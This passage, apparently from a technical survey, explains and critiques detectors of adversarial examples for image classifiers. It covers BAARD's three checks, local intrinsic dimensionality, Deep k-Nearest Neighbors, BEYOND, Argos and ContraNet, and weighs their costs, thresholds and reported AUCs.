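Suppose the training data also contain fours at (6, 7), (4, 5) and (5, 7). All three are closer to the altered image than any of the threes. A search that ignored labels would return these fours and give a score of 0.07 instead of 0.12. The altered image would then look much less suspicious because it resembles its true class.

Outlier detectors often search the whole training set. For example, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses a test by Sun and colleagues that scales each list of latent features to length 1 and measures the Euclidean distance to the k-th nearest training example. For lists of length 1, Euclidean and angular distance rank neighbours in the same order, so the test differs from BAARD's check mainly in that it doesn't use the predicted label.

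Like the Mahalanobis distance, the local check detects unusual combinations of normal values, which the global check misses. But the local check can miss a large change to a single feature. With 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, two random examples are typically about 32 apart in Euclidean distance. Moving one feature of one example by 6 standard deviations raises this to about 32.6, which is well within the normal variation. The global check catches almost all such changes.

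### Where distances fail

The 2021 version used Euclidean distance and no sampling. Chang and colleagues indexed the examples of each class in a separate ball tree, which groups nearby examples into nested balls so that a search can skip groups that are too far away. They averaged the input's distances to the 10 nearest examples of its predicted class and rejected the input if the average exceeded a threshold for that class.

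This threshold is a quantile of the corresponding distances for clean data, and the quantiles are the same as for the box. By default it is the largest distance, so one isolated clean example could loosen the check for its whole class.

The check can work even if the attacker's budget is smaller than the threshold, as long as the original image is far enough from the wrong class. Their warning that it fails in this case is therefore too pessimistic when the classes are well separated. A change of length 2 can reduce an image's average distance to the nearest threes by at most 2. With a threshold of 5, the check still rejects a four that starts at a distance of 9, because it ends up no closer than 7. If the four starts at 6, the same change can bring it to 4, and it passes.

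Photographs of different classes are thoroughly mixed together in raw pixel space, so many already lie close enough to training examples of a wrong class to pass the check. Used alone on CIFAR-10, the 2021 check had an AUC of 97% against changes of Euclidean length up to 16.6, but only 54% against changes of length up to 2. On MNIST, where the classes are easier to separate, the AUC for changes of length up to 2 was 77%.

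Distances to the training examples also become more alike as the number of features grows. With two independent, normally distributed features, the nearest of 1,000 training examples is typically about a thirtieth as far away as the average one. With 512 such features, it is only about 9% closer, so we learn little from which example is nearest.

Chang and colleagues switched to angles partly because angles had proved more robust on sparse data with many features, but angles also lose contrast in high dimensions. Two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost always between 82 and 98 degrees apart. Real latent features are not independent, and the data may vary in far fewer directions than there are features. The loss of contrast is then milder, by an amount that depends on the network and the data.

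### The cost of finding neighbours

A plain search compares the input with every stored example, so computation and storage both grow in proportion to the training set. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has about 1.28 million training images. Storing 2,048 latent features for each image, at four bytes per feature, takes about 10 gigabytes, and a detector that examines several layers needs more.

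An index doesn't always make the search for nearby training examples efficient. Chang and colleagues describe ball trees as efficient even for large data sets with many dimensions, but Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, point out that indexing stops being efficient if the data vary in too many directions. This makes sense because when all examples are about equally far away, a search can rule out very few balls.

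The 2023 version of BAARD limits computation by sampling m training examples from each class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so m = 1,000 keeps one in five. If the data locally fill d dimensions, the number of examples within a distance r grows roughly as rᵈ, so keeping one in five multiplies the distances to the nearest neighbours by about 5^(1/d), which is 2.2 in two dimensions but only 1.08 in twenty. Chang and colleagues found some instability at small m, but performance barely changed with m beyond that, as expected if d is fairly large.

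### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The same relation between distance and number of neighbours underlies local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Let F(r) be the probability that a random training example lies within a distance r of the input. The LID is

LID = lim (r → 0) r · F′(r) / F(r).

If F(r) is proportional to rᵈ, the LID is exactly d. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius quadruples the number of neighbours, so the LID is 2 even if the sheet sits in a space with thousands of dimensions.

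Ma and colleagues estimate the LID from the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

LID ≈ −[(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹.

The estimate depends on the ratios between the distances and not on their size. Two invented neighbourhoods with k = 4 show the difference:

| Distances to the four neighbours | Average distance | Estimated LID |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

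Ma and colleagues compare an adversarial point and a normal point that have the same average distance to their neighbours. BAARD's local check would give both points the same score. However, the adversarial point's neighbours all lie within a narrow range of distances, as they would in a space of many dimensions. Its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is therefore higher, at 4.36 compared with 1.53 for the normal point.

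They expect adversarial examples to have a high LID because clean data lie near low-dimensional surfaces, while an attack can change every pixel and so push the input off its surface. The altered input's neighbours then tend to come from several surfaces, which together spread in more directions than any single surface does.

To reduce computation, Ma and colleagues compare each input with a random batch of only 100 clean images and use the 20 nearest (30 for a data set of house numbers). With ten classes, a batch holds about ten images of each, so at least half of the neighbours usually come from other classes. The nearest fifth of a batch is hardly local in the sense of the definition, where r shrinks to zero. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is unstable for such small samples, but argue that the final step, a logistic regression trained to combine the LIDs from all of the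 network's layers, makes up for this.

LID needs attack examples because of that step. Ma and colleagues add noise as large as the attack's change to the noisy training images, so that the detector doesn't simply learn to reject noise. On CIFAR-10, LID had an AUC of 99% against CW but 82% against a single-step gradient attack. A detector trained only on the single-step attack still reached 93% against CW, so what it learned was not specific to the attack it was trained on.

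*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) reports a more serious gap in LID, which was ineffective against adversarial examples made on another network. Attackers produce such examples when they train a substitute model, as in the attacks on Amazon's and Google's classifiers.

*GradID* (2025) measures the intrinsic dimension of gradients instead of inputs and, unlike the earlier work, hypothesises that adversarial examples have the lower dimension. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) applies LID to language model prompts and notes that the choice of neighbourhood directly affects how well LID separates clean prompts from adversarial ones.

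### Neighbour distances in vision-language models

The simpler measure, average distance to the nearest neighbours, can still work very well. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it on models that place images and texts in a shared feature space. They compared each image with a random batch of 64 or 128 clean images from any class and averaged the ten smallest Euclidean distances. On one version of the CLIP model, the AUC was above 99.6% on all five image-classification data sets.

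The method failed against some attacks on models that merge image and text features in a later network. When the attacker targeted the merged features of the ALBEF model, the AUC on ImageNet was 52%. For a similar model, TCL, it was about 33% on two image-retrieval data sets, which means the method tended to score attacked images as more normal than clean ones. This is probably because its distances use only the output of the image network, while the attack disrupts features computed after that. LID, which also used the merged features, reached 79% on ALBEF and about 84% on TCL in the same tests.

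These results are for attackers who ignore the detector. The AUC drops sharply when the attacker targets the distance. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that a detector based on feature distances caught every attack of one kind, but caught none once the attacker took the detector into account.

### Adding adversarial neighbours

BAARD and LID measure distances only to clean examples. *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues, 2021) adds adversarial ones. Its reference set contains clean images and an attacked version of each. An input surrounded by attacked images is suspicious even if clean images are nearby.

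The method finds the input's five nearest neighbours in latent features and then the five nearest neighbours of each of those, which gives up to 30 examples. It links the input to all of them and decides which neighbours to link to one another by computing

A(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t · d(i, j) + θ)),

where d is the Euclidean distance between neighbours i and j, and training sets t and θ. A link exists if A reaches a cut-off. (Abusnaina and colleagues say that this links nearby pairs, which requires t to be negative.) A graph attention network, which repeatedly updates each example's features with a weighted mixture of the features of the examples linked to it, then classifies the whole graph as clean or adversarial.

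The stored attacks helped in some cases. On CIFAR-10, they raised the AUC against PGD from 86% to 91%, but against CW it stayed at 90%. On ImageNet, they raised the AUC against CW from 81% to 86%. The learned links mattered most in this last case, where the AUC without links was only 77%. Against FGSM on ImageNet, the AUC was above 99% for every arrangement of links, so the links made little difference.

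However, the detector depends on known attacks. When Abusnaina and colleagues trained it on CW and tested it on PGD, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was 63%, compared with 91% when they trained it on PGD. Detection also took about 1.5 seconds per image, which is slow for a service that classifies many images.

### Support that fades with distance

Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, avoid attack examples altogether. Their detector uses support vector machines (SVMs), which score an input for each class by comparing it with selected training examples called support vectors. With the kernel they chose, the radial basis function (RBF), the score for a class is

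s(z) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ ‖z − zᵢ‖²) + b,

where z holds the input's latent features, zᵢ is a support vector, αᵢ is its weight, and b is a constant. The weight is positive if the support vector belongs to the class and negative if it doesn't. Its influence fades quickly with distance. If γ is 1, a support vector contributes 37% of its weight at a distance of 1, 2% at a distance of 2 and almost nothing at 3. An ordinary linear classifier behaves very differently, since it can become more and more confident as an input moves away from all the training data.

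Deep Neural Rejection places one such SVM on each of three layers of the network. With ten classes, this gives 30 scores, which go into a fourth SVM, the combiner. An input far from all training data gets low scores for every class at every layer. Few if any clean training images produce this pattern, so the combiner's scores are low too. The detector rejects the input if the combiner's highest score doesn't exceed a threshold, which Sotgiu and colleagues set to reject 10% of clean images.

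To train the combiner, they split the training data into three parts and repeatedly trained the layer SVMs on two parts and applied them to the third. Otherwise the combiner would have learned from the SVMs' scores on their own training images, and these scores tend to be overconfident.

They use several layers because, near the network's output, even a slightly altered image can become indistinguishable from genuine examples of the wrong class. This also matters for BAARD, which takes its latent features from late in the network. Earlier layers keep more of the original image but separate the classes less cleanly.

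BAARD's local check tests whether the input is close to training examples of the class the network predicted. Deep Neural Rejection ignores the network's label and uses the class with the highest combiner score, so it replaces the network's final decision as well as checking the input.

### Storing fewer examples

Training determines how many support vectors an SVM keeps. Sotgiu (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, explains that this number grows in proportion to the size of the training set and can approach it when there are several classes. On CIFAR-10, the combiner kept all 10,000 of its training examples. Classification time is proportional to the number of support vectors times the number of features, so the detector becomes slow, and the stored examples may not fit on a small device.

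*FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) replaces each SVM with an RBF network. The formula is nearly the same, but the designer fixes the number of stored points, called prototypes, in advance. Training adjusts their positions, their weights and a separate γ for each. A prototype doesn't have to be a real training example, so one well-placed prototype can replace many support vectors.

| Detector and data | Support vectors | FADER's prototypes | Accuracy on clean images, before and after |
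|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, MNIST | 736 | 10 | 98.4%, 98.5% |
| Three layers, MNIST | 14,567 | 560 | 96.1%, 98.9% |
| One layer, CIFAR-10 | 5,257 | 100 | 91.5%, 91.1% |
| Three layers, CIFAR-10 | 25,555 | 900 | 91.3%, 89.2% |

Crecchi and colleagues give the second total as 11,527 and the reduction as about 20-fold, but their figures for the parts add up to 14,567, a 26-fold reduction. They also report no loss of performance on CIFAR-10, although the three-layer version lost two percentage points on clean images. The accuracies can't count rejections as errors, because the threshold rejects 10% of clean images.

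BAARD's random sample also limits the number of comparisons, but it keeps real examples, so it roughly preserves the shape of each class. Ten prototypes for ten digits leave about one per class. That may be enough to classify clean digits, but it has the same weakness as the global check, which describes each class by a single centre.

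## The output check: does the label agree with the evidence?

BAARD's first two checks use the classifier's predicted label but not its probability. The third, the output-coherence check, compares this probability with those the classifier gives the same label on similar training examples, which can now come from any class. If an altered four is classified as a three but still lies among the fours, its neighbours will be fours, which a decent classifier won't classify as threes.

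### Computing the score

In the 2023 version, Chang and colleagues compute the score S3 as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of m training examples, regardless of their labels.
2. Find the k examples with the smallest angular distance to the input, using latent features for images.
3. Run the classifier on these k neighbours. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the probabilities it gives to the label it predicted for the input.
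4. Compare the input's own probability p with these: S3 = |p − μ| / σ.

In the two-feature example of the local check, the altered four had the features (6, 5), which put it closer to several training fours than to any of the threes. Suppose the classifier gives the altered four a probability of 0.97 of being a three, but gives its 100 nearest neighbours an average probability of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.10. S3 is then (0.97 − 0.05) / 0.10 = 9.2. A genuine three would score much lower. If the classifier gives it a probability of 0.96, and its neighbours average 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.02, S3 is 1.

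For images, k is 100 and m is 5,000. The local check uses only 5 neighbours, but this check computes a mean and standard deviation, which would be erratic with 5 values. With k = 100, however, the neighbours are not especially near. A sample of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images contains about 500 of each class, so 100 neighbours amount to a fifth of a class. On CIFAR-100, the sample would contain about 50 of each class, so roughly half of any image's neighbours would have to come from other classes.

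The score also depends heavily on σ. Networks often give their training examples probabilities very close to 1. If the neighbours of a clean three average 0.9999 with a standard deviation of 0.0001, and the three itself gets 0.99, S3 is 99. The classifier is right and almost certain, yet the score is ten times that of the altered four. The published algorithm sets no lower limit on σ to prevent this.

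### From labels to outputs

Chang and colleagues' 2021 check used the neighbours' labels instead of the classifier's outputs. It found the 100 training examples nearest to the input by Euclidean distance, or 30 for small tabular data sets, and computed the share that carried the predicted label. It rejected the input if this share fell below the predicted class's threshold, which was learned from clean data.

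The output check is meant to catch adversarial examples that lie in a small pocket, where the classifier's label conflicts with everything around it. Earlier studies found that adversarial examples tend to lie in large connected regions instead. An input in such a region can still have neighbours that contradict its label, because the check looks only at training examples, and a good classifier labels nearly all of those correctly.

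The two versions give different results if the classifier is also wrong about the neighbours. Suppose it classifies fours written in a certain style as threes, including most of those in the training data. Given a new four in that style, the 2021 check would detect that the neighbours' labels (four) disagree with the predicted label (three). In the 2023 check, S3 would be low because the classifier treats the input the same way it treats the neighbours.

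The two checks also differ when the neighbours are divided. Suppose 50 are threes with probabilities near 1 and 50 are fours with probabilities near 0. Then μ and σ are both about 0.5, and the newer score, S3, can't exceed about 1 whatever the input's probability is. The 2021 check would give a share of 50%, which is low for a three if most clean threes have almost only threes as neighbours. In chemistry, a divided neighbourhood is the standard reason to call a prediction equivocal, so the 2021 check is closer to Hanser's third question. Even a few neighbours from the predicted class lower S3 a lot. With 5 threes near 1 and 95 fours near 0, σ is about 0.22 and S3 is at most about 4.4.

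On MNIST, the 2021 check alone had an AUC of 96% at an L∞ budget of 0.3 and 87% at an L2 budget of 2. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 57% and 66%, though the 66% was the best of the three checks at that budget. Chang and colleagues also found the output check the most effective of the three against the CW attack, whose small changes leave the neighbours mostly unchanged.

### Why a stronger attack can look more normal

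The result changes if the attacker keeps altering the four after the label flips, as APGD does because it is designed to make the classifier as wrong as the budget allows. The latent features move from (6, 5) to about (8, 3), in the middle of the threes. The 100 nearest neighbours are now threes, with an average probability of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The classifier gives the altered four a probability of 0.999, so S3 is (0.999 − 0.98) / 0.02, or about 1, down from 9.2.

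This explains how the check can miss a strong attack, but not why it would do worse than chance. An attack that looked exactly like clean data would give an AUC of 50%. On CIFAR-10, the 2023 check's AUC fell below that at L2 budgets of 0.6 and above, so attacked images tended to score as more normal than clean ones. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's growing confidence in the wrong label. But the neighbours must also change, because in the first case, raising the probability from 0.97 to 0.999 with the same neighbours would increase S3 from 9.2 to 9.5.

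The rest of the explanation is probably that the neighbours are training images. The network was fitted to these, so it classifies them with very high confidence. It is often less confident about a clean image that wasn't in the training set, even if it gets the label right. If such an image has a probability of 0.92 and its neighbours again average 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.02, it scores 3. The adversarial image scores 1 because the attack has raised the network's confidence to the same level as for the training images.

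Attacks that reverse the score are strong only relative to the smaller ones that already fool the classifier. Reversing the score takes a budget of 0.6, but APGD fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier at least 95% of the time with 0.3. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, a change of length 0.6 alters each value by about 0.011, or about 3 of the 256 brightness levels.

The choice of latent features makes the problem worse. In a ResNet, only one layer and the softmax lie between the latent features and the output. To make the network classify an image as a three with high confidence, an attacker therefore has to move its latent features towards those of the threes, so its nearest neighbours become threes too. In raw pixels, a change of length 2 is probably small compared with the distances between photographs, so the 2021 check would have used much the same neighbours before and after the attack.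 Its AUC of 66% at that budget is poor, but still better than chance (50%). Latent features should give better neighbours for clean images, but they also let an attack on the classifier change the neighbours that the check relies on.

### Counting disagreement at every layer

One remedy is to also check earlier layers, where an altered image may still resemble its true class, as Deep Neural Rejection does. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds the 75 nearest training examples at each layer and counts how many have a label other than the candidate label j. The total over all layers is the nonconformity α(x, j).

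An invented example with four layers shows how this works for an altered four that the network labels "3":

| Layer | Fours among the neighbours | Threes | Other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 70 | 0 |
| Total | 175 | 112 | 13 |

Of the 300 neighbours, 188 disagree with the label "3" and 125 disagree with "4". To judge whether these counts are high, Papernot and McDaniel take a calibration set of clean examples kept out of training and count how many neighbours disagree with each example's correct label. A label's p-value is the share of calibration examples with a count at least as high as the label's. If 15 of 750 calibration digits have a count of 125 or more, and 3 have a count of 188 or more, the p-values are 2% for "4" and 0.4% for "3".

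The method predicts the label with the highest p-value, here "4", and calls this p-value the prediction's credibility. It also reports a confidence, which is 1 minus the second-highest p-value. In this example the confidence is 99.6% and the credibility is 2%, so the image is much more like a four than like anything else, but it is very unusual for a four. BAARD's output check gives a single number and keeps the classifier's label, whereas this method can sometimes also recover the right label.

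If new clean inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set, only about 5% of them will have a p-value below 5% for their true label. A defender who rejects inputs with credibility below 5% should therefore reject at most about 5% of clean inputs, without having seen an attack. This guarantee does not cover how many attacks have low credibility. Credibility is also not the probability that the label is correct. Papernot and McDaniel note that most adversarial examples had credibility below 50%, but a threshold of 50% could also reject up to half of all clean inputs.

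The method recovered the correct label for 94% of MNIST digits altered by CW, while the network alone classified 0.7% correctly. Against the basic iterative method, an early relative of PGD, it recovered only 17%. On German traffic signs, it recovered 75% against CW and 14% against the basic iterative method. Papernot and McDaniel conclude that an attack is harder to detect if it moves many of the neighbours into the wrong class. The same weakness reverses BAARD's score, and the early layers reduce it but don't remove it.

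The method assumes that the early layers place an image among examples of its true class. This is reasonable for centred digits, but less so for photographs, whose nearest neighbours in raw pixels often belong to another class. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on CIFAR-10 and reported an AUC of 62% against FGSM and 51% against PGD. On ImageNet the figures were higher, at 89% and 78%, so the use of photographs alone doesn't explain the poor CIFAR-10 results. The paper also lists the method among those that depend on attack examples, which seems wrong, since its calibration set is clean.

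Someone reviewing a rejected input could also look at its neighbours to work out what went wrong. Papernot and McDaniel give the example of a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football. A standard network labelled the photograph "basketball". The ten nearest training images with that label showed basketball players, and the ball in the photograph resembled a basketball in colour and position. When they cropped the ball out, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours to tennis players.

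To get past this check, an attacker has to align the input with the wrong class at many layers. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) notes that Papernot and McDaniel's own attempt to do this was quite unsuccessful, but He and colleagues report that adaptive attacks can bypass the method.

### Consulting a second network

He and colleagues' own detector, BEYOND, uses altered copies of the input as the neighbours instead of searching the training data. It makes 50 copies by flipping, cropping, changing the colours or converting to greyscale. The input and its copies then go through a second, self-supervised network, which learned without labels to give an image and its altered copies similar representations. He and colleagues add a small classification layer on top and train it with labels, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

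BEYOND applies two tests. The first counts how many of the 50 copies get the same label from the second network as the original image got from the classifier. The second counts how many copies have representations close to the original's, as measured by cosine similarity. BEYOND rejects the input if either count is too low. (The published algorithm counts the dissimilar copies instead and still rejects low counts, which must be a mistake.) The thresholds are set using only clean images, so the detector is attack-agnostic in the strict sense.

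The label test and the similarity test detect different attacks. If an attack fools only the classifier, the second network still labels the image a frog while the classifier labels it a ship, so the labels disagree. If the attack also disturbs the second network, the labels may agree, but flipping and cropping tend to weaken the attacker's carefully arranged change. The copies then become less similar to the original, which the similarity test can detect. BEYOND therefore assumes that an attack won't both fool the second network and survive the alterations.

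He and colleagues offer a mathematical justification, but the minimum distance it guarantees may be too small to separate attacked images from clean ones. They assume that an alteration reduces the length of the attack's effect on the representation from a to b, and derive that the attacked image is at least a − b from its altered copy. If the length shrinks only from 10 to 9.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.1, and a clean image could easily be further than that from its own copies.

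The case for BEYOND therefore rests on its results, which are strong. Against attackers who ignored the detector, the AUC was about 99% for FGSM, PGD and CW on CIFAR-10, and between 95% and 98% on ImageNet. Using more copies improved detection, up to about 50. How the second network was trained also mattered. On CIFAR-10 with PGD, four self-supervised networks gave AUCs between 95% and 98%, but a fifth, DeepCluster v2, gave only 89%. He and colleagues point out that this network learned to place images near the centres of clusters, instead of learning directly that an image and its copies belong together.

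The alterations have to preserve the label. Flipping an image of a frog does this, but flipping a "turn left" sign changes its meaning to "turn right", so a defender of a traffic-sign classifier would need a different set of alterations.

A more recent detector drops the copies and uses only the second network. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a separate network, the verifier, and scores an input as 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. If the classifier labels an image "ship" and the verifier gives "ship" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9. This score is more informative than checking whether both networks choose the same label, because it is still suspiciously high when the verifier only narrowly agrees.

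The verifier starts as an exact copy of the classifier, so at first it makes all the same mistakes. Vashagh and Razavi-Far then train it to recover the original label from adversarial examples that fool the classifier, so their detector is not attack-agnostic. The training also lowered the verifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 86%, compared with 93% for the classifier. When the verifier is wrong and the classifier is right, their disagreement can cause a false alarm. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set the thresholds on clean images to keep false alarms near 5%. A white-box attacker limited to small L∞ changes still got past the detector more than half the time on CIFAR-10.

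### Redrawing the image from its label

A detector can also test a label by using an image generator to draw what the label describes. If the label is "three", the generator completes the picture as a three, and the result should match the original only if the original looks like a three.

*Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (Kiani, Awan and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector called Argos that uses this idea. Argos redraws the image with PixelCNN++, a network that generates one pixel at a time based on the pixels before it and the label. Redrawing a whole image this way gives poor results because errors build up as the generator gets further from the real pixels, so Argos redraws only a quarter of the image at a time. In a 32-row image, it redraws rows 9 to 16, then 17 to 24, then 25 to 32, each time keeping the original rows above. A fourth picture combines all three redrawn parts. When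 the classifier mistook a "go straight" sign for "go straight or turn right", one of the redrawn pictures looked like a mixture of both signs.

Argos computes four scores:

- the distance between the classifier's latent features for the original and for the combined picture;
- the difference between the classifier's output probabilities for the original and for the redrawn pictures;
- the probability of the original image according to a generator, regardless of the label;
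- the probability of its latent features given the predicted label.

Only the first two use the redrawn pictures. The other two come from earlier detectors and measure typicality, much like the global check. An ablation on CIFAR-10 suggests that they do most of the work against attackers who ignore the detector:

| Scores used | AUC, DeepFool | AUC, PGD | AUC, CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two from redrawn pictures | 87% | 73% | 76% |
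| The two from earlier detectors | 84% | 97% | 90% |
| All four | 92% | 97% | 99% |

Adding the redrawn pictures to the two earlier scores raises the AUC by 8 percentage points for DeepFool and 9 for CW, but doesn't change it for PGD. These gains may overstate the pictures' value, because the fourth score alone reaches 90% for DeepFool and the third alone reaches 99% for CW. Kiani and colleagues found the redrawn pictures more useful against an attacker who knows the detector.

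According to its paper, Argos makes no assumption about the attack, but one of its two detectors is a random forest trained on examples from two attacks, DeepFool and PGD. The other is an isolation forest, an anomaly detector fitted only on clean images. Argos accepts an input if the sum of their scores for "clean" is high enough.

Argos assumes that the true and predicted classes look different. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 92% of DeepFool attacks on traffic signs, but 58% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on a subset of ImageNet with several similar classes. If an attacker gets a truck labeled "automobile", or a long-haired cat labeled "dog", the redrawn picture may match the original quite well.

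The same reasoning applies to clean images that the classifier gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, Argos separated these from other clean images with an AUC of 84%. It caught an aeroplane labelled as a ship, but missed a tanker truck labelled as an aeroplane, probably because the truck's metal tank looks like part of a wing. Kiani and colleagues regard rejecting misclassified clean images as useful in safety-critical systems.

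*MixDefense* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) redraws the whole image at once. It first rejects images with too much noise, which deals with large changes, and passes the rest to a detector called ContraNet. An ordinary generator, given only the label "bird", might draw a yellow bird in a tree when the original shows a red bird in the sky. ContraNet therefore has an encoder that summarises the original image, and its generator combines this summary with the predicted label. According to a later version, *What You See is Not What the Network Infers* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2022), the encoder supplies colours and textures, and the label determines what the picture shows.

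The comparison of the two pictures needs some care, because even a good reconstruction differs from the original in many pixels. Yang and colleagues train a third network, M, to judge the similarity. For each clean training image x, they generate one picture x⁺ with the correct label and one picture x⁻ with a wrong label. They then minimise

max{ d(M(x), M(x⁺)) − d(M(x), M(x⁻)) + margin, 0 },

where d is an ordinary distance. If the margin is 1 and the distances are 0.4 and 0.9, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the wrong picture further away. Once the wrong picture is at least 1.4 away, the loss is zero. The wrong labels take the place of attacks, so ContraNet never needs an adversarial example and is attack-agnostic in the strict sense.

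Yang and colleagues argue that an attacker can remove the contradiction only by making the image look like the predicted class, and that such an image would no longer be an attack. This would be true if ContraNet measured resemblance the way people do. But the encoder, the generator and M are also neural networks, and an attacker may find changes that affect their outputs without changing what a person sees. The argument therefore depends on these networks being much harder to fool than the classifier.

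ContraNet also has to generate clean images well, or it will reject them. MixDefense reduced the share of clean CIFAR-10 images handled correctly from 94.3% to 90.3%. That is about 70% more errors, though Yang and colleagues call the result on par with the original. The drop was only 0.4 percentage points on MNIST and 1 point on traffic signs.

### What a second opinion costs

| Method | What the defender adds | Cost |
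|---|---|---|
| BAARD's output check | A sample of training examples | About 10 megabytes for 5,000 images with 512 latent features |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | The training set's outputs at every layer | One neighbour search per layer |
| BEYOND | A self-supervised network with 20.6 million parameters | 51 passes through that network per image |
| Verifier | A second classifier, trained on attacks | One extra pass; about 0.4 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image |
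| Argos | An image generator, plus some attack examples | 107 seconds per 100 images |
| ContraNet | An encoder, a generator and a similarity network | 10.4 million parameters, 1.8 billion operations per image |

BAARD's check needs little computation per input because the defender can run the classifier on the sample in advance. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors needs far more storage, since an early layer may have tens of thousands of outputs. At 20,000 outputs per image and four bytes each, MNIST's 60,000 training images need 4.8 gigabytes for one layer. Papernot and McDaniel speed up the search with locality-sensitive hashing, which usually puts similar examples in the same group, and compare the input only with the examples in its group.

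BEYOND doesn't have to store or search a reference set. In He and colleagues' comparison it took 1.12 seconds, while the latent neighbourhood graph, which does have to search one, took 9.22. Argos is slow because it draws pixels one after another. Kiani and colleagues estimate that drawing its three pictures in parallel would make it about three times as fast, but it would still take about a third of a second per image.

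BAARD's check is the only one of these that also works without a neural network, but it can fail on a decision tree. A fully grown tree usually gives every training example a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so if all the neighbours belong to one class, σ is zero and S3 is undefined. The 2021 check didn't have this problem because it only counted labels.

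## Combining the checks and setting the thresholds

BAARD's three checks can give different results for the same input. For example, a four altered so that the model labels it a three may have no extreme feature but still lie far from every training three. Chang and colleagues have used two rules to combine the results into one decision. The 2021 version of BAARD rejected an input if it failed any check. The 2023 version uses a logistic regression to weigh the three scores.

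### When any check can reject

The order of the 2021 checks affects only the computing time, because an input that fails any check is rejected. Choosing a good order saves little time in normal use, since most inputs are clean and a clean input usually goes through all three checks.

The false alarms add up, however. If each check rejects 2% of clean inputs and the checks are independent, the share that at least one of them rejects is

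1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%.

If the checks all rejected the same 2% of clean inputs, the total rejected would also be 2%. If three checks were independent, a designer would have to set each one to reject about 1.7% of clean inputs to keep the total at 5%.

The 0.98 quantile used for CIFAR-10 in 2021 should make the local check reject about 2% of clean inputs. The global check could reject far more because it applies that quantile separately to each of 3,072 features.

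A check that can't detect a particular attack still adds false alarms. Suppose an attack raises the first check's score by three standard deviations and leaves the other two unchanged, and that all scores follow bell curves. If each check is set to reject 2% of clean inputs, and an input is rejected when any check flags it, the three checks together catch 83% of these attacks. The first check alone, with its threshold set to reject 5.9% of clean inputs, would catch 92%. But if another attack raises only the second score, the first check alone would catch 6%, while the three together would again catch 83%. Adding checks therefore helps only if the defender doesn't know which attack to expect.

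### Weighing the scores

The 2023 version computes

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁S1 + w₂S2 + w₃S3)).

Logistic regression fits the constant b and the three weights so that P is high for adversarial examples and low for legitimate ones in a hold-out set. Because this rule adds the scores, it can reject an input with several mildly suspicious scores even if none is extreme. The table compares the two rules on three independent scores, with equal weights in the sum and a total false positive rate of 5.9% for both.

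| Effect of the attack | Caught if any check can reject | Caught by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| One score rises by 3 standard deviations | 83% | 57% |
| All three rise by 1.5 standard deviations | 64% | 85% |

Logistic regression can use unequal weights, but it learns the weights from the attacks in the hold-out set. If those attacks showed up only in S1, it would put nearly all the weight on S1 and miss most attacks that show up only in S2.

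S3 is especially hard to weight because strong L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 lower it instead of raising it. A regression fitted to weak attacks would give S3 a positive weight, so a strong attack would look safer on this score and the other two scores would have to rise enough to compensate. If any check can reject an input on its own, an input that fails one check is rejected even if it passes the others.

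S1 and S2 also have different scales, and S2 needs a much larger weight to have the same influence. Common software penalises large weights by default, so the regression could underuse S2 unless the designer rescales the scores first.

P is also usually higher than the actual probability that an input is an attack, because attacks are usually much rarer in use than in the hold-out set. If half of the hold-out set is adversarial but only one input in a thousand is an attack in use, a P of 90% corresponds to an actual probability of just under 1%. It's therefore better to choose the threshold from the false positive rate on clean inputs than to reject everything with a P above 50%.

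### Evidence that the checks complement one another

The 2021 AUCs of the individual checks on CIFAR-10, side by side, are:

| Check | L∞ budget of 0.3 | L2 budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 85% | 53% |
| Local | 97% | 54% |
| Output | 57% | 66% |

The output check was the worst of the three checks at the L∞ budget and the best at the L2 budget. It also did better than the local check on MNIST at the L2 budget.

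These results are a good reason to use more than one check, but they don't suggest that the combination would detect small changes to photographs well. If the three CIFAR-10 scores were independent and followed bell curves of equal width, the best weighted sum would have an AUC of about 98% at the L∞ budget. At the L2 budget, its AUC would be about 67%, only one percentage point higher than that of the output check alone.

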